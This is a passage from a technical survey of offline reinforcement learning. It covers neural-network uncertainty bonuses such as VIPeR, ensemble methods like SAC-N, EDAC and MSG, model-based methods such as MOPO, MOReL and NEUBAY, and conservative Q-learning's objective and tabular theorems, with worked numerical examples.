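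All these theorems concern the hardest member of a family of problems. In the planted-subset problem, any subset of the right size is possible, so observing one state gives almost no information about the others. In a robot, by contrast, nearly identical joint angles usually lead to similar next states, and a learned transition model can exploit this. Restricting the family to such problems would exclude most of the hard cases. Merging states can even make evaluation easier. If the function class gives all states at a step the same value, $\bar C$ is 1 however poor the ordinary coverage is. The lower bounds therefore don't imply that a method will fail on a particular dataset. Good results on a benchmark also don't show that the function class is complete, because the problem may be easy for another reason.

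Che's 2025 survey leaves open whether a combination of conditions close to practice is sufficient: complete trajectories from a behavior policy, data that cover one good policy, and a function class that contains the value of every policy. Che suspects that it is, and that the multi-step approach of Tkachuk and Weisz would work there too.

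## Uncertainty bonuses from neural networks: wide networks, ensembles and learned models

PEVI's bonus requires a known feature vector for every state-action pair. A neural network's features change as it trains, so no fixed matrix can be used to measure how much data lies in each feature direction. Theorists have mostly dealt with this by studying networks so wide that their features barely change. Practical methods train several networks, or several models of the environment, and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

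### Networks so wide that they become linear

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\max(w_i^\top x,\,0),$$

where $x$ is a state-action pair written as a vector of length 1, each $b_i$ stays at $+1$ or $-1$, and training adjusts only the vectors $w_i$. Near the starting weights $W_0$,

$$f(x;W)\approx f(x;W_0)+g(x)^\top(W-W_0),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $W_0$. The right-hand side is linear in $W$, with $g(x)$ as the features. In a wider network, each unit has to move less to fit the same data, so the approximation improves as $m$ grows. In the limit, training behaves like linear regression on $g(x)$. This limit is the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, which for this network tends to

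$$k(x,x')=\cos\theta\cdot\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. It is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Rewards don't appear in the formula, so the way the network generalizes is settled before training starts.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023) built an offline algorithm with a guarantee on this basis, *VIPeR* (value iteration with perturbed rewards). Using $g(x)$ in PEVI's quadratic bonus would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so VIPeR adds noise to the data instead. Like PEVI, it works backward from the last step. At each step it makes $M$ copies of the regression data, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every label, and trains one network on each copy. It also randomly shifts the point toward which the regularization penalty pulls the weights. The value estimate is the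 lowest of the $M$ predictions.

The linear case shows why this works. In a ridge regression with a penalty of weight 1, this noise scatters the fitted coefficients with covariance $\sigma^2\Lambda^{-1}$. The prediction for a pair with features $\phi$ then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, which is PEVI's bonus with $\beta=\sigma$. A normal variable falls at least one standard deviation below its mean with probability 16%, so all $M$ networks fail to do so with probability $0.84^M$. To rule this out at every state-action pair and every step with probability $1-\delta$, the theorem sets

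$$M=\frac{\log(H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{0.173}.$$

With 10 steps, $10^{30}$ state-action pairs and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 430 networks. In the experiments, 10 or 20 networks worked best among the ensemble sizes tried in the main search.

### What the VIPeR theorem requires

If $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy and $K$ the number of trajectories, the loss is at most on the order of

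$$\frac{C^*H^{5/2}\,\tilde d}{\sqrt K},$$

up to logarithms. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ takes the place of the number of features. If $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of the $n=K/H$ data points used at one step, it is about

$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+\mathbf{K})}{\log(1+n)}.$$

For 1,000 copies of one state-action pair, $\tilde d$ is 0.9. For 1,000 pairs at right angles to one another, it is 59.

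In the worst case, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bound on $\tilde d$ grows as $n^{(d+1)/(2d)}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. This is slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, so the bound on the loss would grow with more data. The theorem gives a useful rate only when the data lie in few enough directions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that $\tilde d$ can be much smaller in practice.

The required width is at least on the order of $(K/H)^{10}$. For $K = 1{,}000$ trajectories of $H = 10$ steps, that is $10^{20}$ hidden units before including any other factors. The networks in the bandit experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units.

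The theorem also assumes a strong form of completeness. The Bellman update of *every* bounded function, not only of functions in the class, must be an infinitely wide network of the type above with norm at most $B$. As with linear MDPs, this restricts the transition probabilities themselves. In a deterministic environment, every transition probability is 0 or 1. If two nearly identical state-action pairs lead to different states, the probability of reaching either state jumps between 0 and 1 from one pair to the other. Representing that jump requires a large $B$ and therefore a large $\sigma$.

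In their bandit experiments, VIPeR did better than methods that compute a bonus from network gradients, and the time it took to choose an action didn't grow with the dataset. On simulated robots with continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover, the method as analyzed struggled to learn any good policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora added a term that pulls each network's value for the current policy's actions toward the ensemble mean. With this term, VIPeR averaged 78 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 68 for TD3+BC. But the term also reduces the networks' disagreement about those actions, which was supposed to make the method pessimistic.

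### Fixed features and learned features

In the example with $10^{20}$ units, the proof limits the total distance the weights move to about 100, so each unit's weights typically change by one part in $10^8$. The features therefore remain those of a random network.

Practical networks learn which inputs matter. Suppose a robot's state has 50 sensor readings, of which only three affect the reward. A trained network can learn to ignore the other 47, but the kernel treats states that differ in those readings as dissimilar, however much data shows that the readings are irrelevant. A bonus computed from the initial features would then be too large for such states. It could also be too small for states that had similar features initially but that the trained network has learned to separate.

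One of the baseline methods Nguyen-Tang and Arora tested used the full matrix of network gradients, and another version kept only its diagonal to reduce computation. The full matrix did not always do better, which they take as a reason to doubt kernel-based uncertainty in practice.

### Smooth nonlinear classes

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differentiable Function Approximation is Provably Efficient* (2022) doesn't need nearly linear functions. It studies functions $f_\theta(s,a)$ that are three times differentiable in their parameters $\theta$. The price is a condition on the data, which requires some $\kappa>0$ with

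$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f_{\theta_1}-f_{\theta_2})^2\big]\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

for all parameters, and a similar lower bound on the average of $\nabla f_\theta\nabla f_\theta^\top$. In other words, the data must determine every parameter, and the regression loss must curve upward in every direction.

Ordinary networks violate this condition. Swapping two hidden units changes $\theta$ but not the function, so the left side is zero while the right side is positive. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect, and the gradient condition fails too. Networks with the common activation $\max(u,0)$ aren't differentiable everywhere.

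Di, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare functions instead of parameters, which removes the problem with swapped units. Their uncertainty at a state-action pair $z$ is

$$D(z)=\sup_{f_1,f_2\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|}{\sqrt{\sum_k\big(f_1(z_k)-f_2(z_k)\big)^2/\sigma_k^2+\lambda}},$$

where the $z_k$ are the recorded pairs, the $\sigma_k^2$ are estimated label variances and $\lambda$ is a small constant. It measures how much two functions can differ at $z$ if they nearly agree on the data. For linear functions, $D$ is at most PEVI's square root with variance weights. With enough data, the loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ times the total of $D$ along the optimal policy, and for linear MDPs this matches the best possible rate.

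The coverage condition is now

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f_1-f_2)^2\big]\ \ge\ \kappa\,\max_z|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|^2 .$$

If two functions in the class differ by 1 on a region with 0.1% of the data and agree elsewhere, $\kappa$ is at most 0.001. The theorem requires on the order of $H^6/\kappa^2$ trajectories, times a logarithm of the class size. With $H = 10$ steps, that is at least $10^{12}$ trajectories. A more flexible network raises this requirement, because it can represent functions that differ only in smaller regions. If the network can fit any values, two functions can agree on the whole dataset and differ by $H$ at any state-action pair missing from it, so every such pair gets the largest possible bonus.

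The condition also requires data everywhere, even though the bound involves only the optimal policy. Di and colleagues say this requirement can be too strong in practice and leave single-policy coverage to future work. Their completeness assumption, like VIPeR's, applies to the updates of all bounded functions.

### Disagreement among Q-networks

With networks of ordinary size, researchers choose an estimate of uncertainty $u(s,a)$ and subtract $\alpha\,u(s,a)$ from the regression label. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out this general form. Bai, Wang and colleagues use the standard deviation across an ensemble of Q-networks in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They justify this with the linear case, where an ensemble that sampled the Bayesian posterior would reproduce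 PEVI's bonus. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) makes the same argument for Bayesian networks, then applies the method to deep networks, where the equivalence no longer holds.

Bai and colleagues found that subtracting the disagreement from the labels was not enough. In linear regression, the penalty on large weights keeps predictions reasonable away from the data, but it did not do so for deep networks. They therefore added training examples that pair a state from the dataset with an action from the current policy. Each added example is labeled with the network's own estimate minus a multiple of the disagreement.

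A theorem shows that, in linear MDPs, the quadratic bonus remains valid with such examples if their labels are the true Bellman updates. Computing those labels would require knowing rewards and transitions outside the data, so the algorithm uses its own estimates. The theorem's multiplier also grows with the number of steps and the square root of the number of features, whereas in the experiments the multiplier on the ordinary labels worked best between 0.0001 and 0.01. The method averaged 74 on the 15 datasets on which VIPeR later scored 78.

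*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) introduced a simpler method, SAC-N. It uses the lowest of $N$ estimates in every label:

$$r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i\le N}Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the minimum is approximately the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For independent normal estimates, the multiple is 1.5 with 10 networks, 2.5 with 100 and 3.0 with 500, so going from 10 networks to 500 only doubles the penalty. The last term in the label counteracts the pessimism because it rewards random behavior. It raises the value of states where the policy spreads its probability over many actions, including unrecorded ones.

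This slow growth helps explain why SAC-N needed between 200 and 500 networks on data from the hopping robot, though five or fewer were enough on some datasets collected during training. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still names the large ensemble as the method's main drawback. EDAC, a variant from the same 2021 work as SAC-N, needed fewer than 50 networks. It penalizes them for having similar gradients with respect to the action. If the networks all give the same value and slope at a recorded action, they also give nearly the same values at unrecorded actions nearby. If their slopes differ, their values diverge as the action moves away from the data. EDAC averaged 76 on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, a strong result in 2021.

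These penalties work as PEVI's bonus does only if the interval around the estimate contains the true Bellman update. In a simulator, one could check a related property by running the policy from many state-action pairs and counting how often the actual return falls inside the ensemble's interval. Bai and colleagues did a weaker test on a walking robot. Disagreement was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher for those actions with a little noise added, and much higher for very noisy or random ones. Disagreement therefore rose with distance from the data, as it should, but this does not show that the intervals are wide enough, and neither does a good benchmark score.

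### Shared and independent targets

Every network in SAC-N trains on the same pessimistic label. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this can raise value estimates instead of lowering them. They analyze very wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy and differ only in their starting weights. Let $X$ be the recorded pairs and $X'$ the pairs reached one step later under the policy. After training, the predictions at $X'$ depend on the labels at $X$ through the matrix

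$$C=k(X',X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}.$$

Repeated bootstrapping multiplies everything by $B=I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$. If $e$ is the vector of one network's random extrapolation errors at $X'$, the amounts subtracted from the mean estimate are

$$\text{independent labels: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Be)^2\big]},\qquad\text{shared labels: }B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. With independent labels, each network bootstraps from its own predictions, and the result can't be negative. With shared labels it can, because $C$ contains regression weights, some of which may be below zero.

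Suppose the errors at two pairs have standard deviations 0.1 and 1, and the first row of $B$ is $(1,\,-0.5)$. The shared penalty at the first pair is $0.1-0.5=-0.4$, so subtracting it *raises* the estimate by 0.4. With independent labels and uncorrelated errors, the penalty is 0.51. Similarly, when fitting a straight line, lowering the points at one end can raise the prediction at the other.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear value functions. In 221 of them, the shared penalty raised the value estimate for at least one state-action pair.

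PEVI and VIPeR also bootstrap from a shared pessimistic value, but their theorems still hold because, under their completeness assumptions, the bonus at each step bounds that step's regression error whatever value function the labels contain. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare the estimate with what the same networks would predict without pessimism, so an estimate can be optimistic in their sense and still lie below the true value. For ordinary ensembles, there is no proof that disagreement among members bounds the regression error at each step.

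Disagreement between networks can also miss uncertainty. In a one-step problem, if an action occurs only once, networks that fit the data exactly all predict its recorded reward, so their disagreement is zero. VIPeR avoids this by adding noise to the labels, which gives a state-action pair visited once a standard deviation of $0.71\sigma$ in the tabular case.

In the practical method, MSG, each network learns from its own labels, and the policy maximizes the ensemble mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. These are average scores from 2022 on the two D4RL datasets with the largest maze:

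| Dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, "play" | 40 | 47 | 73 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 48 | 58 | 71 |

On the maze tasks, versions with shared labels failed completely at both ensemble sizes, though their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On the locomotion tasks, the shared minimum did as well as MSG with four networks, but with 64 its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less computation, but they were unreliable on the mazes. MSG often still needed an extra penalty on the policy's actions, mainly on narrow expert data and on robots that fall over easily. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that an ensemble can't evaluate bad actions if the data contain none.

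### Learned dynamics models: MOPO and MOReL

A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and trains the policy on simulated trajectories, called rollouts. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, so the training labels don't depend on earlier estimates. But a policy can exploit mistakes in the model just as it can exploit mistakes in a Q-function.

Write $\hat P$ for the learned transition probabilities, $\hat J$ for returns in the learned model and $\hat d^\pi$ for the share of time that $\pi$ spends on each pair there. If the rewards are known, a telescoping argument like the one in the first section gives

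$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V^\pi(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty proportional to an uncertainty estimate $u(s,a)$ from every simulated reward. If $u$ is at least as large as the bracket for every policy, a penalty of $\gamma u$ makes the simulated return a lower bound on the true one. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return then satisfies

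$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^\pi}\big[u(s,a)\big]$$

for every comparison policy $\pi$. This is PEVI's "twice the bonus" again, with the bonus averaged over visits in the learned model.

The bracket is at most $V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between $\hat P$ and $P$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $V_{\max}=100$, a distance of 0.001 everywhere gives a bound of 19.8, and a distance of 0.01 makes the bound uninformative. In a deterministic environment, a model that predicts the next state even slightly wrong is at a total variation distance of 1 from $P$. A useful bound then requires a value function that changes little between nearby states.

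MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (also from 2020), uses a cutoff instead. It treats a pair as known if the model's total variation error there is at most $\alpha$. Any other pair leads to a halting state, where the episode effectively ends with a low reward. Suppose for simplicity that rewards are never negative, the halting state pays nothing and planning in the model is exact. Then

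$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma V_{\max}\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}+V_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^T\big],$$

where $T$ is the time at which $\pi$ first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. At $\alpha=0.001$, the first term is again 19.8. If the comparison policy stays among known pairs for 200 steps, the second adds at most 13.4.

Both theorems require a bound on the model's true error, which nobody can compute from the data without further assumptions. In practice, as Bai and colleagues describe, MOPO and MOReL estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of models. But models with the same architecture and data can make the same wrong prediction. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between ensemble disagreement and accumulated prediction error in simulated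 rollouts of a running robot. Disagreement is therefore a good indicator of where the model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't provide the bound on the size of the error that the theorems require.

Published scores for MOPO vary widely. On one dataset from the hopping robot, it scores 33 in the table by Bai and colleagues and 104 in the one by Ni and colleagues.

### Uehara and Sun: the worst model consistent with the data

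Uehara and Sun's guarantee needs no estimate of the error at individual pairs. Their learner starts from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models and keeps the set $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ of those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It then solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}}J_M(\pi),$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ in model $M$. If the true model is in the class, it survives the selection with high probability, so the minimum is a lower bound on the true return. The loss against a comparison policy $\pi$ is then at most the largest gap between $J(\pi)$ and $J_M(\pi)$ among the surviving models. These models are all accurate on the data, and a change of distribution gives a bound on the order of

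$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

According to Di and colleagues' summary of the result, realizability and partial coverage are sufficient. Completeness isn't needed, because a correct model determines the value of every policy. This doesn't contradict the planted-subset counterexample, because a model class for that problem must include a different model for each possible subset, so $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ grows with the number of states.

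The difficulty is computational, because the learner has to find the worst model in $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ for every policy it considers, and with neural networks this set is infinite and hard to describe. Taking the minimum over a few trained models is a poor substitute, since they might all be far from the true model.

### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

Ni and colleagues drop the lower bound and maximize the average return over plausible models. In their two-armed bandit example, the data contain only arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 with probability one half. A learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls arm 0. Their policy depends on what has happened so far, so it can try arm 1 a few times after deployment and stay with the better arm. This loses a little reward if arm 1 is worse, but can gain a lot if it is better.

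Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one of them for each rollout. It doesn't penalize rewards, but it stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Most model-based methods use rollouts of only a few steps to limit model errors, while NEUBAY's often run for 64 to 512 steps. After $H$ simulated steps, the training label is

$$\hat r_1+\gamma\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\hat r_H+\gamma^HQ .$$

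With $\gamma=0.99$, a label that uses $Q$ after a 5-step rollout includes 95% of any overestimate in $Q$, but only 13% after a 200-step rollout. Long rollouts therefore weaken the overestimation loop, as long as the model stays accurate. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts once disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile in the dataset, the average locomotion score fell from 80 to 23, and the value estimates became far too high.

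These are average scores next to those of the best pessimistic model-based method on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using returns from the real environment, as is common for these benchmarks.

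In tests that added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, small penalties made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average (79.8 and 80.4), while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On medium-quality data from the hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but on AntMaze every penalty lowered the score. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behavior or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behavior and narrow coverage.

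## Conservative Q-learning: the objective and its tabular theorems

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes values without estimating uncertainty, whereas methods that use ensembles or learned models need such an estimate to set their penalties. CQL adds a term to the Q-function's loss that lowers the values of actions the learned policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used baselines in the field.

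### Building the objective

Write $\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_k$ for the usual regression target, the Bellman update of the current Q-function estimated from the data. The simplest version of CQL adds one term to the squared error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

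The new term lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$. The squared error resists, but only for recorded actions, so the values of out-of-distribution actions should fall the most. Still, this version lowers every value to some extent. CQL therefore also raises the average value of the recorded actions, replacing the first term with

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

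To evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$, one sets $\mu=\pi$. To learn a policy, $\mu$ should follow whatever policy the current Q-function favors. CQL achieves this by choosing $\mu$ adversarially, with a bonus for its entropy $\mathcal H(\mu)$, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. In each state,

$$\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\mathcal H(\mu)\Big\}=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

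and the maximizing $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The full objective is then

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

In the first section's example, five actions are all worth 10, the data contain one of them, and the estimates for the other four are 13, 11, 9 and 7. $\mu$ puts 83% of its probability on the action valued at 13, so most of the downward push falls on the estimate that a maximum would select. The recorded action receives 4% of the downward push and all of the upward push.

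Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the previous policy $\rho$, which makes $\mu$ proportional to $\rho\,e^{Q}$. This variant trained more steadily on a robotic hand with 24 joints. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp must be estimated from samples (ten random actions and ten from the current policy), and the estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. Another variant penalizes the variance of the Q-values across actions.

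None of these versions needs a model of the behavior policy, because the term that raises Q-values uses the recorded actions directly. Conservative Q-learning adds about 20 lines of code to a standard online algorithm.

### The tabular update

With a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the minimum has a closed form. Let $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ be the frequency of an action among the recorded actions in state $s$. For fixed $\mu$, setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

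$$\alpha\big(\mu(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)+\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_k(s,a)\big)=0,$$

and therefore

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi Q_k(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

Suppose the data contain a common action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu$ equal to a policy that picks each action half the time, one update shifts the targets as follows:

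| | Frequency in the data | $\mu$ | Without the raising term | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common action | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.056 | +0.044 |
| Rare action | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| Average under the 50–50 policy | | | −0.278 | −0.178 |
| Average under the behavior policy | | | −0.100 | 0 |

CQL raises the value of the common action, so it does not give a lower bound for every action. It still underestimates the policy's overall value, but by exactly 0.1 less than the version without the raising term.

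If this is the last decision of an episode, CQL overvalues the common action by 0.044. At earlier decisions, bootstrapping also carries back the penalties from later states. If every state looks like this one and $\gamma=0.99$, CQL underestimates the policy's value by 17.8 and even the common action's value by 17.6.

The formula fails for an action that never appears in the data for that state. The loss has no squared-error term for such an action, so the loss keeps falling as the action's value goes to minus infinity. The tabular analysis therefore assumes that every action appears at least once in every recorded state, which excludes the actions that cause the most trouble in practice. In a neural network, the values of similar actions are linked, so lowering the value of an unrecorded action also lowers the values of similar recorded ones, and the squared error counteracts this. The tabular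 theorems don't describe this effect.

### When the estimate is a lower bound

Theorem 3.1 covers the version without the raising term. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of recorded visits to a pair, and let $C$ be a constant that depends on the randomness of rewards and transitions and on the confidence level. If $\mu$ uses only recorded actions, then with high probability

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ Q^\pi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\frac{C\,V_{\max}}{\sqrt{n(s_t,a_t)}}-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

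for every action in every recorded state. The expectation starts from $s$ and $a$. With $\alpha$ large enough to outweigh the sampling error, $\hat Q^\pi$ is a lower bound for each action.

Theorem 3.2 covers the full version with $\mu=\pi$. Averaging the penalty over the policy's own actions gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\Big)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}=\chi^2(s),$$

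the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data. It is never negative, and it is 1.78 in the example. The estimated value of the policy in a recorded state satisfies

$$\hat V^\pi(s)\ \le\ V^\pi(s)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\frac{C\,V_{\max}}{\sqrt{n(s_t)}}-\alpha\,\chi^2(s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $n(s)$ counts visits to the state. (The threshold for $\alpha$ in the proof uses counts of state-action pairs, which can be much smaller.) The estimate is a lower bound if $\alpha\,\chi^2(s)$ is at least the sampling error in every state.

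With $C=1$, $V_{\max}=100$, $\gamma=0.99$ and 10,000 visits to each state, the sampling error is 1 per step, and the theorem requires $\alpha\ge0.56$ for the 50–50 policy. At that threshold, the penalties add up to 100 over the effective horizon, which equals the largest possible return, so the lower bound holds but is of little use. For a policy that takes the rare action 11% of the time instead of 10%, the theorem requires $\alpha\ge900$. The threshold grows without limit as the policy approaches the behavior policy, because the penalty shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains.

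The guarantee holds only if values are raised under $\hat\pi_b$. Kumar and colleagues show that under any other distribution, some policy's value would rise. For instance, if the update in the example raised both actions equally, the value of a policy that takes the rare action 30% of the time would rise by 0.044.

Theorem 3.3 is about the complete algorithm, where $\mu$ is the softmax policy proportional to $e^{Q}$ and the learned policy only approximates it. Ignoring sampling error, the learned policy's value is still underestimated if

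$$\chi^2(s)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\max_a\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the two policies, and $\chi^2$ now measures how far the softmax policy is from the data. If the softmax policy is the 50–50 policy of the example, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 0.36. If the softmax policy takes the rare action 11% of the time, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 0.001.

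Kumar and colleagues interpret the condition as slow policy change and use a low learning rate for the policy. But a low learning rate only keeps the policy close to its previous version. If the Q-function changes quickly, a slowly updated policy can end up far from the softmax policy, which violates the condition.

### A wider gap and a safe improvement

In the example, the update left the behavior policy's average value unchanged and lowered that of the 50–50 policy by 0.178. Theorem 3.4 generalizes this. With a large enough $\alpha$, the learned gap between the average value of recorded actions and that of actions from $\mu$ is wider than the true gap. The penalty must outweigh errors from the previous round. If those errors favor $\mu$ by 1 in the example, $\alpha$ has to exceed $1/1.78=0.56$. (The published proof has the sign of this error term reversed, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

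Theorem 3.5 identifies the policy that CQL favors in the tabular setting. Write $\hat J$ for returns in the model that the data imply, and $\hat d^\pi$ for the policy's visits in that model. The policy with the highest CQL value solves

$$\max_\pi\ \hat J(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d^\pi}\big[\chi^2(s)\big].$$

This is BRAC's value penalty with the chi-squared divergence as the distance. CQL with a fixed $\alpha$ therefore keeps a permanent bias, like the proximal methods that Buckman and colleagues analyzed. Suppose that in a problem with a single decision, it is clear from a huge dataset that the rare action is worth 0.1 more than the common one. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best penalized policy takes the better action only 14.5% of the time. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for the lower bound shrinks as the data grow, so the user has to reduce $\alpha$.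 They also describe a modified loss in which the penalty shrinks with the number of visits.

Theorem 3.6 turns the penalized objective into a comparison with the behavior policy. For the policy $\hat\pi$ that solves it, with high probability,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\hat\pi_b)-2\Big(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d^{\hat\pi}}\Big[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,(1+\chi^2(s))}{n(s)}}\Big]+\big(\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi_b)\big),$$

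where $C_r$ and $C_T$ are constants from the error bounds for rewards and transitions. The last bracket is the improvement in the estimated model. It is at least as large as the total penalty of $\hat\pi$, since $\hat\pi_b$ has no penalty and $\hat\pi$ still scores at least as high after paying its own. The middle term allows for differences between the estimated model and the real environment. An action with frequency $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ has $n(s)\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ recorded visits, so errors are large for policies that favor rare actions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality expresses this through $\chi^2$.

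With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$, all constants equal to 1 and a learned policy at divergence 1.78 in every state, the error term is about $47{,}000/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to each state. At $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed improvement in the model is 17.8. The theorem therefore guarantees an actual improvement only if $n$ is more than 7 million.

Raising $\alpha$ can reduce the guaranteed improvement $\alpha\chi^2$, because it also keeps the policy closer to the data, which shrinks $\chi^2$. In the single-decision problem, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the rare action's probability from 55% to 14.5% and the guaranteed improvement from 0.0225 to 0.00225.

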